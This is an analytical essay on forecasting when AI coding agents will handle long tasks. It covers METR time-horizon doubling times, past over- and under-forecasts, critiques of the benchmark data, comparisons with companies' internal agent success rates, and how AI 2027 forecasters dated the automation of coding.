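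Malo and colleagues apply the same method to the frontier models on METR's list, those among the most capable when released. They start in 2023 and exclude any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, METR's limit for reliable estimates. They estimate a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days.

The range around the projected dates comes from bootstrapping, which METR also uses for individual models, but here models are resampled instead of tasks. The line is refit and extended 10,000 times, and the range covers the middle 90% of the results.

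That range shows how much the dates depend on which models are included. The calculation behind it treats each model's horizon as exact, even though METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR instead resamples tasks, groups of related tasks and individual runs, and gets 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023. Neither calculation accounts for a change of task suite, or for the notable models METR doesn't have time to test.

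Both calculations assume the trend will continue, so they omit the largest source of uncertainty. Malo and colleagues estimate that AI will reach 50% success on month-long tasks between April 2027 and February 2028. When they start the trend line in 2019 instead of 2023, their central estimate is November 2028, nine months after that range ends.

### From 12 hours to a work-month

Malo and colleagues count a work-month as 167 hours. A 12-hour horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach that length (167/12 ≈ 13.9, and log₂ 13.9 ≈ 3.8). This would take about 16 months at 129 days per doubling, or about 24 months at 196 days, METR's long-run figure. METR has published doubling times for several starting years, on both the original task suite and the revised one of January 2026.

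| Trend starts in | Task suite | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | original | 196 days | 24 months |
| 2023 | original | 165 days | 21 months |
| 2023 | revised | 131 days | 16 months |
| 2024 | original | 109 days | 14 months |
| 2024 | revised | 89 days | 11 months |

Counting from Opus 4.6 in February 2026, these figures put the work-month between January 2027 and February 2028. Most of that spread comes from the starting year.

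Statistics alone can't determine the right starting year for a trend. Starting early includes more models, but the oldest ones, such as GPT-2, have little in common with a 2026 coding agent. Starting later describes current methods better but leaves few data points. A forecaster who tries several starting years can also easily end up choosing the one that gives the steepest line. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in 2024, and other companies then trained models in the same way, which is a reason independent of the chart to expect a break in the trend around that year.

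Forecasters must also decide whether to extend the trend from the newest model's result or from the trend line. Counting sixteen months from the release of Opus 4.6 gives June 2027 for work-month tasks. Malo and colleagues' line reaches a work-month in September 2027, because its value for February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was released, is only about eight hours. The line is probably the safer starting point, because a model that sets a record on a noisy test is more likely than others to have had a lucky result.

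### Has progress really accelerated?

METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), was about seven months. At that rate, METR expected that in under five years agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. It also noted that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months since 2024, but that estimate was based on only six models.

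Later estimates of the doubling time were mostly shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) gave about 135 days for the year so far, compared with 185 for 2024. METR's January 2026 revision gave 131 days since 2023 and 89 since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated about 3.6 months.

METR changed its tasks twice during this period, so part of the fall in doubling time could come from those changes. The table shows that on the original suite alone, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by 87 days. Switching to the revised suite, the first of the two changes, cuts it by another 20 days. Most of the steepening was therefore already visible before METR changed any tasks.

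The revision made the trend since 2023 steeper because the estimates for GPT-4 fell while those for newer models rose. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the oldest models and kept its original estimates for them.

The November figure is harder to interpret because it comes from a much longer suite in which most of the human times are estimates. It is about 110 days, between METR's January figures for the trends since 2023 and since 2024. By itself, it is not evidence that progress sped up again during 2026.

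The Epoch Capabilities Index supports the earlier acceleration. It also began to rise faster in early 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the revised estimates. The index combines many benchmarks and doesn't use human timings, so METR's choice of tasks can't explain the change.

The best evidence of a further acceleration since 2025 comes from a single company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and examined data that included results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main estimate that, on Anthropic's own benchmark index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other sources of error, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing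 power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but called that share very uncertain.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to the report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that METR's report "is missing too much".

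The published data also fit a one-time jump in scores from a larger model, with no faster progress afterward. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, its previous largest. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that the public models alone could show such a jump, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well.

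A single jump in capability brings every later forecast date forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward more than near ones. The evidence for some increase in slope looks fairly good, but the evidence that the rate doubled is much weaker and covers only one company.

### Straight line, upward bend or S-curve

METR fits an exponential because it matched the models of 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, a curve that climbs to infinity by a fixed date. The best argument for extending it is that growth stayed close to exponential as horizons rose from seconds to hours, even though companies changed how they trained their models during that time. A forecaster who expects a bend in the next year has to explain why none of those changes produced a larger bend. The exponential is an imperfect description, however, because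 the doubling time since 2024 has been much shorter than the long-run average.

Those who expect faster-than-exponential growth usually argue that better models speed up AI research, so the next models arrive sooner and speed it up further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds in this way, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. This argument depends on whether each improvement in the models keeps speeding up research enough. Research problems may get harder, and experiments need computing power and time however quickly an agent writes the code. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion.

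The horizon trend could also bend upwards without any such feedback, because very long tasks may not be much harder than fairly long ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra, who works at METR, observes that people routinely split a month-long project into separate pieces, though they can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test. If all long projects can be split cleanly, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others, and the measured horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project so precisely might itself be a two-month task.

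The argument for an S-curve is that resources are limited. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because companies won't be able to keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning as quickly. In this form of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. While it was a small part of the training budget, a company could increase spending on it tenfold without spending much more in total. Once it is a large part, that spending can grow only as fast as the whole budget, which depends on chips, electricity and investment. These can't keep growing at the same rate indefinitely.

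Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the result. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's older tasks are all scored automatically, so horizons on them could keep rising even after progress on other kinds of work slows.

A forecaster can know that growth must eventually slow without knowing when. The same difficulty arises with adoption curves. METR warns that small differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

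To see how much the trend's shape matters, suppose the horizon starts at 12 hours and the first doubling takes 129 days. Each later doubling could take as long as the one before it, 10% less time, or 10% more.

| Each doubling takes | Time to a work-month (167 hours) | Time to a work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 14 months | 23 months |
| the same time | 16 months | 31 months |
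| 10% more time than the last | 18 months | 43 months |

The forecast date for the work-month moves by about four months, much less than the 13 months between the dates given by the fastest and slowest doubling times METR has published. For the work-year, the gap grows to 20 months. With bends this gentle, a forecast for the next year or so depends more on the current doubling time than on the shape of the curve, while a longer forecast depends more on the shape.

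### Forecasts that were too high

Extrapolations of coding progress have been both too high and too low. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified by extending the trend in models' Elo ratings, which come from people choosing between two models' answers, and converting the ratings into benchmark scores. They predicted that the best agents would score 87% by the start of 2026, but thought this might be too low because their method left out recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

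The best score at that point was about 81%, so the prediction was six points too high. But OpenAI's later audit implies that a model that always wrote correct code could have scored only around 84%, which is also below the prediction. The error is therefore weak evidence that the researchers overestimated the models.

AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, forecast too high a score on the same benchmark. It put the best score at 85% by the end of August 2025, but the actual figure was about 75%, according to a commenter in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025).

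The faster-than-exponential line that accompanied AI 2027 was also at least several months early, and faulty tests can't explain that miss. It showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5, released that August, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The model with the longest 50% horizon in Malo and colleagues' data came out in April 2026, and its 80% horizon was still only 3.1 hours.

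Greenblatt had also taken seriously the possibility that the 50% horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025, on the argument that companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. The argument was reasonable, and companies did increase reinforcement learning, but progress became only somewhat faster, much less than the argument had suggested.

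### Forecasts that were too low

On 14 January 2026, when the leading model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Extending the 2019 to 2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

Five weeks later, METR published its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This was below Cotra's median, but one more doubling would reach it, and ten months of the year remained. In early March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the estimate would be above 100 hours by the end of the year. If it doubled every 129 days, it would grow from 12 hours in February to about 70 by the end of December.

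In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can complete tasks that take people about a working week, according to Faisal's account of METR's new suite. That matches the top of Cotra's January range three months early, though the tasks have changed since her forecast. Her January median was clearly too low, but we don't yet know whether her March correction was the right size.

An attempt to replace the exponential fared worse. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the curve had already passed its inflection point, where growth begins to slow. The next leading model, Opus 4.6, had about twice the estimated horizon of its predecessor. That estimate was too uncertain to refute the curve alone, but the models that followed had even longer horizons. The researchers had said that they wanted to show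 how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Their result illustrates METR's warning that early data reveal little about where an S-curve will bend.

Malo and colleagues ran the most systematic check, a backtest, which fits a method to earlier data only and compares its predictions with later data. They fitted a line to the frontier models of 2023 and 2024 and extended it to the eight frontier models released after coding agents arrived in February 2025. All eight had longer 50% horizons than the line predicted. The median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6, which is 1.85 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the rate since 2023.

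Eight misses out of eight are weaker evidence against extrapolation than they seem, because the misses are not independent. All eight predictions come from one line, and if its slope is too low, every later model will tend to lie above it. The backtest is closer to a single observation that progress was faster from 2025 on than in the two years before. The researchers add that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result.

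Forecasters also underestimated the acceleration at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Greenblatt had given weight to a scenario that was too fast for 2025, then expected too small a speed-up for 2026. Both times, the likely direction of change was easier to predict than its size or timing.

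### What the record means for the next two years

Malo and colleagues' projections extend one line that starts in 2023 and another that starts in 2019.

| Level on METR's tasks | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Work-week, 50% success | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Work-month, 50% success | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| Work-month, 80% success | September 2028 | August 2030 |
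| Work-year, 80% success | January 2030 | August 2032 |

The data behind both lines end in April 2026, so GPT-6 Astra is an early test of both. If its result on the new suite is comparable with the older results, a model reached the work-week in September 2026, about three months earlier than the faster line implies and 14 months earlier than the slower one. This is a good reason to prefer the faster line for the near future, but it isn't conclusive, because it comes from one model on a suite whose human times are mostly estimated.

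Moving the faster dates even earlier to correct for past forecasts that were too low would be a mistake, because the trend line since 2023 already includes the models that beat the earlier trend. Multiplying its predictions by 3.6 would count the 2025 acceleration twice, unless the forecaster had separate evidence of another acceleration. METR's work at Anthropic is such evidence, but the published part is too limited to support a precise correction.

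The past underestimates all occurred because forecasters gave a lot of weight to a long period of slower growth just as growth was speeding up. The same method would produce overestimates if growth slowed, because the trend line would then be fitted to too much of the fast period. Almost all of the past forecasts were made while growth was accelerating, so they give little information about how well forecasters would recognise a slowdown.

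Even the choice between the two established rates makes a large difference over two years. A 40-hour horizon would grow to about 2,000 hours (a work-year) if it doubled every 129 days, but only to about 530 hours (just over three work-months) if it doubled every 196 days. Both horizons are far longer than the tasks METR used to measure either rate.

The chart can also be accurate for METR's tasks but overestimate progress on work inside a company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, compares the projections with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. It finds that the 80%-success horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's chart would predict.

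## Do test results match what coding agents achieve in real work?

Coding agents do worse at real work than METR's chart suggests. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model that can complete test tasks taking people about a working week. In October, agents at OpenAI completed just under half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The results differ partly because they measure different things, and partly because test tasks are easier for agents than real tasks that take people the same amount of time.

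### How test tasks differ from ordinary work

A program scores every task in METR's older suites, which excludes most work whose quality is a matter of opinion, such as choosing a design that other programmers will find easy to extend. The instructions are also unusually complete. Second Thoughts quotes the makers of HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, who aimed for unambiguous instructions that need little extra context. They acknowledge that real engineering usually depends on earlier decisions that are hard to summarise. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

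Agents in these tests have no colleagues to consult or negotiate with. Few of the tasks penalize a single mistake, whereas a bad change to a live payment system could lose money before anyone noticed. The test environment changes only when the agent changes it, and few tasks require the agent to conserve a scarce resource. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind METR's chart, lists most of these differences.

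The human timings also make agents look better, because METR's testers are new to each project and need longer than its maintainers would.

Tests put agents at a disadvantage in one way, because nobody corrects them halfway through. In real work at Microsoft, reviewers asked for more software tests and the agent added them.

### Witkin's objections to the data

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that METR's results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. One of his objections is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR rated its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors that distinguish real work from tests, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

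The 30% figure is for models from early 2025 and is long out of date. METR also found that its results were fairly consistent across levels of messiness, according to Second Thoughts. But none of the tasks was very messy. The HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while METR would score writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. METR's reply is therefore convincing for slightly messy tasks, but it doesn't establish whether the results hold for very messy ones.

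Witkin also objects that models may have been trained on the answers. METR itself reports that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in METR's suite and found that 11 had public solutions, while in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Memorised answers would make every measured horizon too long, but they would distort the trend only if newer models benefited more than older ones. This is possible, since newer models are trained on more recent data.

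Witkin's most serious complaint is that the sample of people METR timed is far too small and biased to represent software engineers. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional contacts. The 140 participants made 563 attempts, and METR used 286 successful ones to time 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin is clearly right about any single task, but random errors partly cancel across the whole suite, and ErnestScribbler's re-analysis found that even a large consistent error would barely change the doubling time.

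METR also paid these people by the hour, which, as Witkin points out, gave them a reason to work slowly. The bonuses he describes partly countered this. Anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task, and the fastest person also received the full rate multiplied by that average. On a task averaging four hours, at $50 an hour, someone who finished first in three hours would earn $450 ($150 in wages, $100 for succeeding and $200 for being fastest). Someone who succeeded in six hours would earn $400. People who thought they could be fastest had a reason to hurry, but the others still gained $50 from each extra hour. It is therefore plausible that some people padded their hours, which would make the horizons too long.

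Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of METR's authors has explained why he thinks the central findings withstand criticism of the method. That seems right for the growth rate. Witkin's objections cast more doubt on the task length, in hours, that METR assigns to each model, and a firm needs that figure to decide which tasks to delegate.

### Marcus's objections to the conclusions

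In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts METR's chart for the sake of argument but disputes what people inferred from it. He was responding to alarm over Claude Mythos, which had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. He mainly argues that success half the time is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99% success.

METR's logistic curve gives a rough estimate of how much a model's time horizon shrinks if the model must succeed more often. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope at about 0.6 on its original tasks. With that slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have these horizons at higher success rates.

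| Required success | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | 32 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

Marcus is therefore right that the choice of standard matters enormously. But if the slope stays the same, requiring 95% success instead of 50% delays the forecast by 4.9 doublings, or about 21 months at 129 days each, without refuting it. The slope may not stay the same, though, as Claude Opus 4.5's unusually short 80% horizon showed.

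How much reliability a firm needs depends on how easily it can check the work. An agent that fails half the time can still help a developer who reads every change before using it, but a company that sends the output straight to customers needs a more reliable one.

Marcus adds that the chart covers only software, and only jobs of a day or two, although engineers may oversee projects for months or years. METR's work on other fields supports the first point, but that point matters little for a forecast about coding. The limit on job length matters more, because METR still has little evidence about very long projects.

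He also suspects that much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters and checking programs, and less from larger models. If so, progress could slow once developers have exploited those tools. The source of this progress doesn't affect what an agent can do now, since firms buy the model and its tools together. Finally, he objects that exponential growth rarely continues indefinitely, which is true but doesn't help predict when it will slow.

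### Passing the tests and being worth merging

The most direct comparison between a coding benchmark and the judgment of working programmers comes from METR, which had open-source maintainers review patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. At that rate, a score of 60% would mean that maintainers would accept patches for about 30% of the tasks.

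OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that some tests had the opposite fault and rejected correct code. This mainly limits the scores of the strongest models, which fail few other tasks. The maintainers' finding, by contrast, applies to every patch that passes, whichever model wrote it.

The older agents in METR's review had no chance to revise their work, so maintainers seem unlikely to keep rejecting half of all passing patches, which would limit any agent to having at most 50% of its work merged. Microsoft's reviewers could ask for changes, and they merged over half of the agent's completed pull requests, even for performance improvements. Microsoft's staff also chose which tasks to assign, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a round or two of comments can make many rejected patches acceptable.

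### What OpenAI and Google measured in their own work

AI companies can also measure how often agents succeed at the tasks employees give them. OpenAI published such figures in September 2026 in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* and updated them in November 2026 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded at researchers' requests. It sorted the tasks by the estimated time a human would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome, as well as any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Leaving out the uncertain cases probably makes the agents look somewhat better than they are, because tasks with a clear outcome tend to be tidier.

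According to the November update, the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents achieve more with help. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

The rates varied widely by type of work. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's update and two articles about it, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The broad categories of communication, analysis and research infrastructure may overlap with the narrower ones.

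| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Task length may explain some of this spread, if checking on a training run usually takes less time than writing the code that runs a model. But the low rates are mostly for building software, which is the work that a forecast of coding adoption is about. An average over all research tasks could therefore make agents look better at programming than they are.

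OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole rise. Such a change could bias the trend in either direction. Researchers may have learned which tasks agents do well, which would raise the success rate. But the September report found that they delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, which would lower it.

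Other evidence suggests that agents had become very useful despite the failures. Several OpenAI teams held sessions to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

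Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model, but for only one period. Its agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. That figure comes from *The Real World vs the Graphs*, in which the technology writer Ramez Naam compares both companies' data with METR's chart.

### Naam's factors of 33 and 41

Naam estimates that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success is 16 minutes, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies benchmark horizons of about nine hours and six hours respectively. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

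The benchmark side of the comparison relies on converting Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores into time horizons. Among the models METR had tested, a gain of about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon, so a model ten points ahead of another would have a horizon about four times as long.

The conversion agrees well with METR's trend. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT. At five points per doubling, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. But the conversion was a summary of METR's results, so the agreement is not independent proof. An error of five points would also double or halve Naam's gap. OpenAI says its models score higher on its version of the index than on Epoch AI's.

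OpenAI's percentages allow a rough check that doesn't use the ECI. The check assumes that all tasks in the two-to-four-hour group took 2.8 hours and all those in the four-to-eight-hour group took 5.7, the geometric midpoint of each range. Drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points gives a horizon for each month.

| Month | 2–4 hours | 4–8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
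| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure at 80% matches Naam's partly by luck, because his includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't. The 50% horizon is more trustworthy because it is close to the length of the tasks OpenAI measured. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's new suite is 40 hours, the gap at 50% success is about 18-fold. It would be larger if OpenAI's researchers were already using a better model.

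A large part of that factor could come from differences in how METR and OpenAI time human work. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the code, a tenfold difference in timing would reduce the gap to less than a factor of two at 50% success, and from Naam's factor of 33 to about 3.3 at 80%. However, the September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, without specifying how familiar that person is with the code. If the estimates describe a newcomer, almost the whole gap reflects harder work or stricter judging.

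Impossible requests also greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If agents could never complete 15% of requests, because the request was too vague or a tool was broken, they would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. At METR's average slope, that would make the 80% horizon about a fifth as long. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for this problem, but he doesn't mention doing the same for Google's nine minutes.

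These differences explain enough of the gap that we can't conclude from it that METR's measurements are wrong. Naam's practical conclusion still looks sound. A manager who expected "nine hours at 80%" on the firm's own work would be badly disappointed.

### A fixed gap or a slower trend

For a forecast, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size, because a factor of 33 is only about five doublings. The table shows the number of months until agents can complete a longer task with 80% success, from each of Naam's two starting points for October 2026.

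| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Work-week (40 hours) | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 8.8 hours | 129 days | 9 months | 18 months | 33 months |
| Internal, 16 minutes | 129 days | 31 months | 39 months | 55 months |
| Internal, 16 minutes | 258 days | 61 months | 79 months | 109 months |

If agents improve as fast on internal work as on the benchmarks, every date is later by the same amount, about 21 months. If they improve half as fast, the work-week date is another two and a half years later and the work-year date another four and a half.

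Naam uses OpenAI's figures for June to October to argue that the gap is widening. The curves fitted above seem to support this, with an increase from 13 to only 16 minutes in seven months. At 50% success, however, they show the horizon growing by a factor of 2.6, close to the 3.2 that a doubling every 129 days would produce.

The 80% result depends heavily on the slope of the curve, because the result is extrapolated from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. The calculated slope fell from 0.69 in March to 0.46 in October. With a slope of 0.6 in both months, the same percentages would imply that the 80% horizon rose from about 8 minutes to about 30, slightly faster than METR's trend.

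Naam's October figure of 16 minutes supports the flatter curve. Agents may have become much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones. But METR's trend predicts only about one doubling between June and October, and a change in the tasks researchers delegated could hide that much progress. The evidence for a widening gap is therefore suggestive at 80% success and weak at 50%. Forecasters should treat slower growth in work that must be reliable as possible but not established.

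### Tasks that need judgment

All of these comparisons involve tasks with an identifiable outcome. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work where most of the difficulty is deciding what counts as good. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

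METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, which cites MIT Technology Review. This result doesn't show how far the models fell short, because a design that needed one more idea and a hopeless one would both count as failures.

Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more realistic test of research, run by a team centred at Princeton. The team asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer the questions. The researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and firmly rejected both.

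The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. When their own AI reviewers pointed out problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents stopped before spending half of their budget for model use.

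Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But the team also spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, and it describes failures specific enough to be convincing. These failures would be hard to detect on a benchmark that gives the agent a goal and checks whether it was met.

OpenAI's records of everyday use show a similar division of labour. In its September report, high-level planning made up very little of the text its agents produced, perhaps because agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to do it themselves. The division may already be shifting. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding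 agent, and one researcher credited the agent with key insights.

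## How do forecasters date the automation of coding?

METR's trend line gives a time horizon for any future date, but it doesn't show how long a horizon agents need before they can take over programming. Forecasters have to choose that length themselves, and of two who worked on the same forecast, one chose six weeks and the other ten years. In April, August and November 2026, the group behind that forecast, the AI Futures Project, moved its dates earlier, partly because agents had improved faster than it expected and partly because it changed its mind about the horizon they would need.

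### Three finishing points

The group's scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, used a milestone called the superhuman coder. According to *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a leading AI company reaches this milestone when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Together, the agents would do 900 times as much work as the company's research engineers could if they all matched its best engineer.

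The group later switched to an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The engineers might still be useful at that point. If agents wrote nearly all of a company's code, for example, the company might want to keep engineers to handle the rest, but losing the agents would hurt it more.

A similar test defines the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, which AI reaches when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. This is harder than automating coding because research includes deciding which experiments are worth running.

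No company is likely to run either test, so someone will have to judge when the result would favour the AI. Both milestones also describe a leading AI company using its own best models, which may be far ahead of those an ordinary firm uses.

### The time-horizon method of AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in March 2025 could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% success. They assumed that this task length would double about every 4.5 months, and chose the length that a superhuman coder would need to reach. They then added about four months for agents to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than they sell.

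The forecasters disagreed most about the required horizon. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of human work, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range of one month to 1,200 years. Lifland's ten years applied to tasks like METR's, timed in METR's way. The corresponding estimate for real work, timed on the best people with strong incentives, was six months. A forecaster who expects test tasks to be much easier than real ones has to require a much longer horizon on the tests.

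The effect on the date depends on whether each doubling takes as long as the last. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doubling times stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. The table leaves out the smaller adjustments, and its starting date is March 2025.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
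|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 work-years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The disagreement about the finishing point shifts the forecast by 28 months if every doubling of the horizon takes the same time, but by only eight if each doubling takes less time than the last, because the later ones go by so quickly. With shrinking doublings, the horizon would become infinite after 45 months, so it would reach any finishing point before the end of 2028. Assuming that doublings shrink therefore determines most of the forecast before any evidence about the finishing point is considered.

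Forecasters who expect doublings to get shorter usually reason that long tasks may need few skills that medium ones don't. Todd's version of the argument, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. If that is right, the process does not end at any particular finite horizon.

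The required horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. The gap between METR's suite and the randomly picked tasks is much smaller than Naam's factors of 33 and 41. Even so, the same agent's horizon would be 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the randomly picked ones, a difference of about two years of progress at METR's recent rate.

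AI 2027's second method estimated when agents would match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of research problems, and then added time for each remaining difference between the benchmark and real work. Lifland's central estimates included 18 months to reach month-long tasks, three months to handle very large codebases, six to work from a vague description without ready-made tests, and about seven to become fast and cheap enough. With the smaller items, they add up to about three and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate, though help from AI would shorten this. This method usefully lists the obstacles, but the estimates for most of them were guesses.

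The code for this second method contained an error. In one example, the authors intended AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder, but the program used 3.06. Correcting the error moved the median date by about nine months. Lifland had also revised both methods after criticism in May 2025, which moved the first method's median from 2027 to 2029 and the second's from 2028 to 2030.

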